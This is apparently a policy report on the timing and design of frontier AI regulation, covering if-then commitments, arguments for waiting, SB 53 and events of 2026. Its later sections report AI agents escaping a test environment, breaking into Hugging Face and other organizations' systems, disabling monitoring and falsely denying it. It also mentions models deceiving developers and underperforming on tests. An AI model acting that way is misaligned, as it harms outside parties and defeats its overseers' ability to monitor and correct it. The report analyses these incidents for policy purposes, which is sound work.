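The comparison is generous to the light rule, because lighter rules often prevent less harm. The last row allows for this by cutting e to 0.1, and the gain nearly disappears. To produce any gain with the other numbers unchanged, the light rule has to prevent at least 6 percent of the harm when it fits. A duty to publish a document might fall short of that if nobody reads the document.

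The formula also leaves out the value of information, which would favor rules that produce evidence. Its results are very sensitive to the harm, D. If D is 1,000 instead of 100, the heavy rule's gain rises from zero to 13.5. People who expect extinction and people who expect expensive cyberattacks could therefore agree on every other number and still disagree about the law. The light rule is attractive partly because people can support it with less agreement about D.

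### If-then commitments

The best-known design for a light conditional rule is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines it as a developer's promise to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay releasing or developing the model if necessary. Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

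His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The *tripwire*, or capability that activates the promise, is the ability to advise a malicious person on how to make and release a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that a chance of success above 10 percent might count as substantial. A developer whose model crossed the tripwire could offer it only in ways that reliably stopped determined users from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If it could do neither, it should not keep the model.

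Evaluators testing for pandemic AI need substitutes for the real task. Karnofsky suggests comparing how well novices do harmless laboratory work with and without the model's help. Researchers could also have a human expert play a future model to learn which steps are hardest, then use the conversations to write quicker tests. Because these tests are approximate, the protections should start when a model comes near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

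Such a rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect the protections to start then, while those who think it will never arrive should see little burden beyond testing. Transformer, the AI newsletter, noted that prominent advocates of evidence-based policy had proposed a very similar blueprint, which maps possible capabilities and harms to policy responses. Advocates of early action and advocates of waiting for evidence may therefore agree more than their slogans suggest.

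Karnofsky acknowledged that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate from many small incidents, and that the tripwires people choose today may turn out to be wrong. He did not expect voluntary promises to restrain companies for long, and thought regulators might be able to use tested versions in about two years, around autumn 2026.

The voluntary versions have had mixed results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies followed with similar frameworks. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, but it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it cannot show that the risk is low, but the tests are not good enough to show that the risk is high.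 In February 2026 it replaced some of its firm promises with nonbinding public goals.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed. He expects a long grey zone in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risks are low but cannot yet make a broadly convincing case that they are high. He also thought Anthropic would have had to pause, possibly for years, to protect its models against state-backed thieves within two years, and he did not want it to pause alone.

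Critics in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite its promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. Defenders answered that the plan had always depended on turning the promises into regulation. Both points favor putting the commitment in a statute, which a company cannot revise by itself. A statute would not remove the grey zone, so legislators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. They could, for example, require the protections whenever a developer cannot show that its model is below the tripwire. That rule would protect more but cost more, because developers would sometimes have to guard harmless models.

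*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing tripwires in 2020 might well have promised to pause when an AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things in some form, and the industry has not paused. Perhaps the 2020 tripwire would have been too cautious, since deception in an experiment is not the same as a disaster. Or perhaps people get used to each new warning sign and raise the threshold for pausing. A legislature can guard against the second possibility by writing the reason for each tripwire into the law and requiring officials to explain publicly why they are changing it.

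## What is the case for waiting?

People who accept that a disaster might be permanent and that legislatures are slow can still favor waiting. Early rules may fit the wrong technology, protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, or do more harm than they prevent. Most people who argue this way would still accept some early rules, usually about disclosure, so much of the dispute is about what a law should require.

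### Nobody has designed the machine

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta before starting his own company. In a June 2023 talk covered by Fortune (2023), he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes a longer version of the argument. LeCun expects AI to become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and airplanes did, with mistakes that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He thinks the debate is pointless until somebody has a "semi credible design".

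He has a point about technical standards. A legislator today cannot specify how to control an AGI without knowing whether it will be a language model or something else, just as an engineer in 1930 could not have specified how much heat a turbine blade must withstand. But governments were already regulating aircraft in 1930. Under a 1926 act, US officials licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. These functions did not depend on the type of engine, so officials could extend them to jets. The comparison therefore supports early registration, inspection and accident reporting, but not early technical standards.

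People also died while jet airliners were being refined. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in flight, killing everyone on board. Investigators traced the failure to metal fatigue, and manufacturers learned from it. Learning from accidents works when an accident kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage to study. LeCun assumes AI accidents will be like that. People who fear an engineered pandemic or a loss of control disagree with him on this point, and the analogy with jets cannot show who is right.

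His view of existing AI has shifted a little. In October 2023, Gizmodo reported, he objected to regulating existential risk when no system could learn as well as a cat. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said language models are smart in two areas, coding and mathematics. In those areas, a computer can check whether a new program or theorem is correct, so a system can improve itself. He thinks this barely works elsewhere, and that human-level AI will take much longer than two or three years.

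Even if he is right about human-level AI, coding is an important exception, because it is the main skill behind cyberattacks and a large part of AI research. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and November 2026 also suggests that progress extends beyond the two areas he named, though the games in that test are still far from the physical world he has in mind. His analogy does not apply to a model such as Mythos, which already exists and can be tested by officials.

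### The technical picture keeps changing

In July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, the policy writer Anton Leicht asked in *A Moving Target* when it is too early to regulate AI. His main example is the EU AI Act. Its drafters first wrote rules mainly for deployed systems. When general-purpose models became the most important kind of AI, legislators added late provisions for them, including compute thresholds and duties before release. These provisions also fit badly, because developers soon began improving results by letting models reason for longer and releasing models in stages. Officials had to adjust the provisions through a code of practice. Leicht thinks that within a year, SB 1047's thresholds would have been similarly poor at identifying the frontier.

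A legislature can't easily solve this by looking ahead. Chips have so many uses that someone who had tracked every data center would still not have foreseen reasoning models. Research is also hard to track, because companies sometimes reveal a new method only when they put it in a product. The effects of AI on jobs and growth are easier to observe, but a new method could greatly increase capabilities before those effects appear, which is also a problem for people who want to wait.

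Leicht therefore rejects both comprehensive regulation and a moratorium. He supports rules on transparency, whistleblowers and outside testing, which don't depend on how a model works, but considers them far too limited to address the problem. Broader legal rules, such as liability, do depend on the technology. Liability is easier to apply to an ordinary tool than to an autonomous agent, where it is unclear who is responsible for what. This is a problem for Aguirre, who relies on liability for AGI in particular.

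Leicht expects if-then rules to do badly. In his view, a condition that leaves the decision to an expert panel is too vague for companies to plan around. A condition based on a specific test gives developers a reason to train for the test, or to make a model do worse on purpose so that the rule never applies. He also thinks legislators get little credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect.

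Anthropic's trouble with its own ambiguous thresholds supports his argument about measurement. The political evidence is more mixed. Three states passed disclosure laws in the year after he wrote, so modest rules were easier to pass than he feared, but none of the three imposed a heavy obligation that takes effect only when a capability appears.

The European example is also less discouraging than it looks, because the legislators found that their draft was out of date and changed it before it became law. They wasted effort, but Europe now has rules for general-purpose models that it would not have if they had waited for the technology to settle.

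*Radical Optionality* starts from the same uncertainty and recommends building government expertise now, so that officials can respond to whichever kind of AI arrives. The recommendation depends on there being a real chance that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who puts that chance near zero would see a new agency as a waste, but for everyone else it is probably the early investment that depends least on predicting correctly how the technology will develop.

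### AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argue that safety is not a property of a model, think society will have time to adapt to AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes this case. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new AI method affects the economy only after companies build products with it, people adopt those products, and organizations change how they work.

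Each step takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to rebuild them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

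Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, they are criticizing aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047, not laws about the harms of present AI.

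But slow adoption by businesses does little to stop criminals, who can start using a model the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal at all. By their account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks abilities that surprise even a model's developers justify extraordinary rules, such as bans on releasing certain products. They argue that misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, which is separate from the speed of adoption.

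Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can often win. When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find vulnerabilities far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders use them too. To defend against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

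Supporters of waiting argue that restrictions gain very little time, because rivals can match the best models within months. To gain more, a government would need to control published weights, then online access to models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The United States tried similar controls on encryption, restricting exports and even opening a criminal investigation of a programmer. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

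This is a good argument against a permanent ban on releasing models, but a few months' delay can still be valuable. A hospital can install a fix in that time if somebody tells it what to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves regard voluntary evaluation before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders a head start. Resilience also takes longer to organize than a restriction on a handful of companies, since schools, power grids and small agencies all have to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. Disclosure duties would help, because developers are often the first to learn what attackers will soon be able to do.

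Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing a model. The last correction matters most for frontier law. In 2025 they had argued that risks arise mainly from deployment, which is a reason to regulate use. But if an unreleased model can attack another company, a law that applies only from release would come too late to prevent it.

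Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their belief in gradual change, because people noticed the misbehaving agents while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That is reassuring about the agents of 2026, but less so about later ones, which may be better at hiding their actions. Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they also want standards for how AI companies run themselves and more research on controlling agents. These proposals are close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the developer's conduct.

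### Tiny chances of enormous harm

*Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper by the economist James Broughel for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (a free-market think tank), warns against arguing that even a very small probability of harm justifies any rule if the harm is large enough. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging.

A rule that reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would save an expected 8 of the 8 billion people alive today. A regulator who values each life at $10 million could justify spending $80 million on it. If the regulator also counts 10^16 people who might live in the future, the expected number of lives saved rises to 10 million, which would justify spending $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output. That figure depends on the one-in-a-billion estimate and the number of future people, and nobody could check either.

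The objection fails if the risk is not tiny. By the same arithmetic, a law that reduced the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent would save an expected 80 million people alive today, without counting future generations. Many people who want early rules think the risk is at least 2 percent. They may be wrong, but calling their argument a Pascal's mugging assumes that the risk is tiny, which is the point in dispute.

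Broughel wants regulators to set the multiplication aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed rule would work. That is sensible for most rules, and it exposes weak ones. Supporters of a six-month pause, for example, would have to explain what will be safer when it ends. But for a disaster that has never happened, much of the evidence has to come from the companies, so his standard is a fairly good argument for requiring them to disclose it. In his list of good regulatory practices, he also prefers information to direct controls, and registration to licensing.

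He is less convincing when he argues that resilience should be the default. He sets out eight scenarios for AGI and finds that resilience is the better choice in four and that either approach might be better in the other four. But in the first four, AGI is impossible, AGI is harmless, or prevention cannot succeed, so resilience is better almost by definition. The count also doesn't reflect how likely each scenario is.

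Broughel does accept strict oversight for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He adds that waiting to see what happens "may not work for existential risks", although he presumes there will be early signs. His position is close to Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons. They would probably disagree most about how much evidence should trigger it.

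### Helping incumbents and slowing innovation

Compliance costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. LeCun has warned that regulating AI research early would strengthen the big technology companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. In his 2026 keynote, he also argued that if people get most of their information through AI, and a few American and Chinese companies own the best models, restricting open models gives those companies power over culture and democracy. He compared such restrictions to limiting the printing press. Broughel adds that agencies tend to pile new rules on old ones, and that an AI commission would look for work to justify its existence.

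There is some evidence for this worry. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's audits, which they can easily afford. But a legislator who fears capture also has reason to worry that companies will use their influence to weaken a law, as they seem to have done with New York's audits.

Laws usually protect small companies with revenue thresholds. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the $500 million threshold in California and New York frees them from extra compliance work. One possible reason is that a startup may have to satisfy a large supplier or customer that is covered. However, the laws impose almost no direct duties on a company without a frontier model.

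The clearest examples of lost innovation come from other fields and from much heavier rules. Golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, reached the market up to ten years late by some estimates that Broughel cites, partly because of European caution about genetically modified crops, and children went without it in the meantime. This is a strong warning about approval systems, which can block a product, but weak evidence about a duty to publish a safety plan. The oldest frontier AI duties, in Europe, have applied for only 16 months, too short a time to show whether they have slowed anyone down.

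Leaving AI unregulated also has drawbacks. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that developers spend too little on safety because they are racing one another and bear only part of the harm they cause. On this view, some regulation is justified, and the difficulty is designing it well.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology gradually. Companies in the model adopt it too quickly when left to themselves, because they do not pay for all of the damage it causes.

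Waiting can be the better choice even when a technology is probably safe. Suppose, as a simplified example, that using AI in a sector this year brings a gain of 1, with a 20 percent chance that it proves harmful. A power grid cannot quickly go back to its old software, so the harm would cause a loss of 8. The expected result is 1 − 0.2 × 8, or a loss of 0.6, so the grid's operator should wait. An advertising agency could switch back within a week and would lose only 2, so its expected gain is 0.6 and it should start now. If a year passes without trouble and the chance of harm falls to 10 percent, the grid operator's expected result becomes a gain of 0.2, and it can start too.

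This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual adoption anyway. But businesses adopt AI slowly because reorganizing is expensive, so they won't necessarily be slowest where the harm would be worst. Acemoglu and Lensman find that one rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough. Their model therefore supports early limits on using AI in places like power grids, and gives little support to either a general ban or no rules at all. It is less useful for deciding how to regulate training, because a stolen or escaped AI model can do damage in sectors that never adopted it.

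### Which laws do these arguments count against?

| Argument | Against early disclosure and reporting | Against early technical mandates and bans | Does it need slow progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown design | Hardly at all | Strongly | Partly |
| Changing technical picture | Weakly, through triggers that go out of date | Strongly | No; fast progress strengthens it |
| Slow adoption | Weakly | Moderately | Needs slow adoption, not slow research |
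| Resilience works better | Hardly at all | Strongly against limits on release | No, but fast progress leaves less time to build it |
| Tiny chances of vast harm | Weakly | Strongly, if the chance really is tiny | No |
| Capture and cost | Moderately | Strongly | No |

Regulatory capture and compliance costs are the only objections that count substantially against every early law, because even a short reporting duty takes staff time and gives lobbyists something to rewrite. How serious they are depends on how much the law requires. A yearly report is a small cost for a company that spends billions on AI, but a licensing system could keep a competitor out of the market.

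Results from 2026 have weakened the arguments that relied on dangerous abilities being far away. LeCun's turbojet comparison depended on there being nothing yet to make safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor have withdrawn their assumption that hacking ability would grow slowly. Their claim about the wider economy has held up better. In May 2026, Thompson still found that growth was average and US unemployment was below 5 percent, so a legislator worried mainly about mass unemployment has more reason to wait than one worried about cyberattacks.

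Fast progress has strengthened Leicht's argument. If the leading training method changes every year or two, a statute that prescribes how to test or build a model may be wrong by the time it takes effect. Waiting for a stable method would not help, because there may never be one.

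## What happened when models arrived that the early rules were written for?

Events in 2026 tested predictions from both sides of the argument about timing. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were already in force when AI agents that could break into computer systems on their own arrived. But the US government responded mostly by asking companies to cooperate, and California's attorney general went to court under older laws.

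### Mythos and the June order

In April, before any government acted, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. SB 53 did not require this, except perhaps by holding Anthropic to promises in its own safety framework.

The danger was real but easy to overstate. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had about two months' head start. The episode shows that a company will sometimes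 voluntarily hold back a valuable product, though a rival might have chosen differently.

Mythos also changed policy in Washington. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the model partly inspired a proposed order on AI safety. President Trump backed away from that order shortly before issuing another on 2 June. The new order asks developers to share models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely, and to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access. It also tells federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse through which technology companies and infrastructure operators, such as hospitals and power companies, can find and fix software flaws.

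Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests and warn some of the people who would need to install fixes. But thirty days is the maximum and sharing is voluntary, so a company could offer three days, or none, and still comply. Ten days after the order, the government instead used a mandatory measure, an export control directive on Mythos and Fable.

### The agent incidents

On July 21, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when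 Hugging Face told it days later.

An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Companies other than OpenAI also had incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. Four advocacy groups are suing five AI companies over such events. The events listed in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) include an attempt to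 hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

It is hard to say how common these incidents are. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the advocacy groups cite reports of companies investigating thousands of events. Without a shared definition of an incident, a brief attempt to open a forbidden page and a two-day attack on another company may each count once. The totals also depend on how hard each company looks, so the company with the most disclosures may not have the least reliable models.

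In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In two cases ABC News covered, the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

### The September accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. Mascellino describes four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The monitoring includes making sure that models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways.

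The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

It also set no deadlines before December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, have agreed that by 31 December they will form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. No deadline applies to the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still be keeping its promise months later without having been audited.

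If the companies keep their word, audits under the accord will begin a year before Illinois requires them, but with fewer guarantees that the auditors are independent or that the public will learn what they find.

### What SB 53 produced

The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of event a frontier safety law should bring to officials' attention. Yet California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It probably fell short because it did not kill or injure anyone. Senator Scott Wiener now thinks it was a mistake to settle for less than SB 1047.

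The act's separate rule on deceptive models fits OpenAI's October disclosure better than it fits the hack, because the agents in the disclosure were working inside the company and one gave a false answer about its conduct. But the rule applies only if there was also a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the public cannot find out whether OpenAI decided there was.

That is because the reports are confidential. The public cannot get them through records requests, and even the versions for legislators and the governor may have redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first yearly summary, with anonymous and combined figures, is due in 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). If the state applies its definition as it did to Hugging Face, that summary could leave out nearly all of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to.

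The summaries of risks from internal use should have been the best early warning, because the July agents were running on experimental models. On the act's default schedule, a large developer could have sent two summaries by the end of June. The attorney general alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. If the company missed them, it couldn't have included them in a summary. Only state officials can say whether the summaries they received were useful.

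The published frameworks did give outsiders something to check. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke the act by breaking its own framework. Transparency laws are supposed to work this way, with outsiders noticing when a company breaks a public promise. But only the attorney general can seek the penalties, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

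California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, after CBS News reported a subpoena in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The caption of his complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. He may have preferred the older laws partly because SB 53's fines are small. OpenAI replies that every major lab has identified the same challenge, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided the case.

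The complaint also suggests that the state's lawyers had received little evidence. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI describes its dealings with the attorney general's office as constructive. Even if the allegation is only partly true, almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack, the attorney general was still trying to find out what had happened, despite a state law meant to generate evidence about AI risks.

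Ziosi and colleagues take a more favorable view in their Carnegie review, calling SB 53 a critical first step. Some contributors to the review have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. They say California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state also still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The law has therefore been tested only briefly and incompletely.

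California has already decided that its existing rules are not enough. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on mandatory outside checks, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The resulting plan, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and would let it order a dangerous model shut down. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement.

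A shutdown power might not have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking. Better monitoring and a duty to report escapes that injure nobody seem more relevant to that case. A member of Congress sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### Did Europe's rules change anything?

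The effect of the European rules is harder to judge. The Commission could not fine developers until twelve days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. The July agents also escaped during the kind of testing that the Act generally exempts.

A published safety framework would not show that Europe had changed a developer's behavior either, because voluntary frameworks were already common and the same companies have also had to comply with California law since January 2026. Better evidence would be a test that a developer ran only because the Commission required it, or a model that it released elsewhere but delayed in Europe over a safety problem. Even a delay would be ambiguous, because European privacy and competition rules can also delay a product.

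### How the predictions did

People who called the risks speculative were wrong about hacking, but they have not been wrong about everything. The known incidents were mostly break-ins and attempted break-ins, and none came close to an engineered pandemic. They resemble LeCun's picture of learning from small mistakes. But people who expect a catastrophe would also expect smaller incidents first, so a year of small incidents is weak evidence for either view over the other. Ziosi and colleagues expect the incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

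The fear that regulation would drive out innovation has little support so far. The same review found striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed, and OpenAI kept releasing models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the same request. A company may ask for rules out of real concern, to improve its reputation, or because complying would cost its rivals more, and we can't tell which from the request alone.

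This was an easy test for regulation, though. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California intervened over SB 1047, a state AI bill that never took effect. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. The result provides almost no evidence about the effects of a licensing system, and nobody can count the startups that would have existed without any state law.

Mandatory transparency did worse than its more optimistic supporters hoped. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, OpenAI published its cases by choice, and the state had to use subpoenas. When SB 53 was signed, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost safety and liability provisions. Critics of those changes can now point to a large incident that the law did not cover. More cautious supporters,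 such as AEI's John Bailey, called transparency only a starting point, and that claim still holds.

SB 53 may have done more than its formal record shows. OpenAI might have disclosed fewer cases without the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its protections for whistleblowers. To find out, researchers would need a similar company that was not subject to the law in a similar year, but the major developers all serve California. Comparing each company's disclosures before and after January 2026 would partly help, but models also became much better at hacking over that period, so either the law or the models' improved skill could explain a rise in reported incidents.

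### Did the government need a statute first?

The government's responses to the events of 2026 were faster than most legislation.

| Response | Preceding event | Time between them | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on sharing models | Mythos, April | About 2 months | Voluntary for developers |
| Export control directive | Release of Fable 5, 9 June | 3 days | Binding |
| September accord | OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack, 21 July | 10 weeks | Voluntary |
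| California's lawsuit | The same announcement | 17 weeks | Depends on the court |
| Deadline for hiring auditors | The same announcement | 23 weeks | Voluntary |

Even the slowest response in the table took less than half of the 15 months that California needed to replace SB 1047. Within ten weeks of a scandal, officials got the leading American developers to promise audits. These responses make it hard to argue that officials can't act in time unless a frontier statute is already in place.

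But the two responses in the table that did not depend on companies' consent relied on existing law. The directive used export controls, and the lawsuit relies on rules about unfair business practices and public nuisance. These general laws are much older than the models but were flexible enough to use. This favors broad powers over detailed AI rules, although broad powers can produce blunt results, such as a ban on foreigners using two models.

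SB 53 shows that passing a law before the models arrive is not enough either. Legislators anticipated that developers might lose control of their models, but required a report only when this caused bodily injury. A better-drafted act could have required OpenAI to promptly report the attack and the smaller escapes that preceded it. It would not have helped Australia, because a report to California does not automatically reach a foreign government.

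Voluntary promises may also depend on the threat of a statute. Companies that expect Congress to act have a reason to show that they can regulate themselves, and the companies signed the accord while the FRONTIER Act was before the House. Finding out whether they would have signed without that pressure would again require a comparison case.

The promises are also easy to undo. President Biden's reporting rules did not outlast his term, and a later president could lose interest in the accord without repealing anything. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, and two of the seven frontier developers that Sexton listed in May, Mistral and DeepSeek, did not sign.

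## How can a law written now be kept up to date?

An updating process only helps with the parts of a law that its drafters expected to go out of date, and SB 53's process does not reach the fault that the Hugging Face attack exposed. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, but only on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That advice does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which left the attack out.

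Arnold and Bernardo think updating may be the most important part of an AI policy, and they explain why legislators hesitate over it: companies can't plan around a definition that may change suddenly, an agency might stretch the law to systems that nobody meant to regulate, and the agency may not understand the technology. The available methods of updating a law handle these worries differently, and they differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

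| Method | Example | Who decides | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Months | The threshold stays |
| Yearly advice | California SB 53 | The legislature | A year or more | The threshold stays |
| Agency rulemaking | FRONTIER Act, July text | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Probably over a year | The threshold stays |
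| Relative definition | Models no more than a year behind the best | Whoever chooses the tests | At once | The line moves anyway |
| Expiry date | A rule that lasts three years | The legislature | On a fixed day | The rule ends |
| Dormant duty | An audit that starts once a company spends $1 billion | Whoever judges that the event has happened | As soon as someone recognizes it | The duty never starts |

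### A broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in the rules

American legislatures often put a broad definition in a statute and let an agency write a more detailed one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why. A statute is hard to pass but has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while an agency can change its own regulation more easily and usually knows more about the subject.

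President Biden's 2023 executive order imitated this arrangement. Its broad definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order directed the Commerce Department to turn this definition into technical conditions. Besides the temporary 10^26 threshold, it set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

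California's SB 1047 shows how drafting can undo this flexibility. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute to perform about as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. That wording would have kept covering models with dangerous abilities as better training methods reduced the compute needed to produce them. Later amendments replaced it with a $100 million cost threshold, and a model had to exceed both the cost and compute thresholds to be covered. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from January 2027, but only a new act could have changed the cost figure.

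In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock point out that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, a leading reasoning model of January 2025. The original compute threshold would also have missed this model, since its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. But even if the agency had later lowered that threshold enough to include such a model, the cost threshold would still have exempted it.

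### Europe lets the Commission change the number

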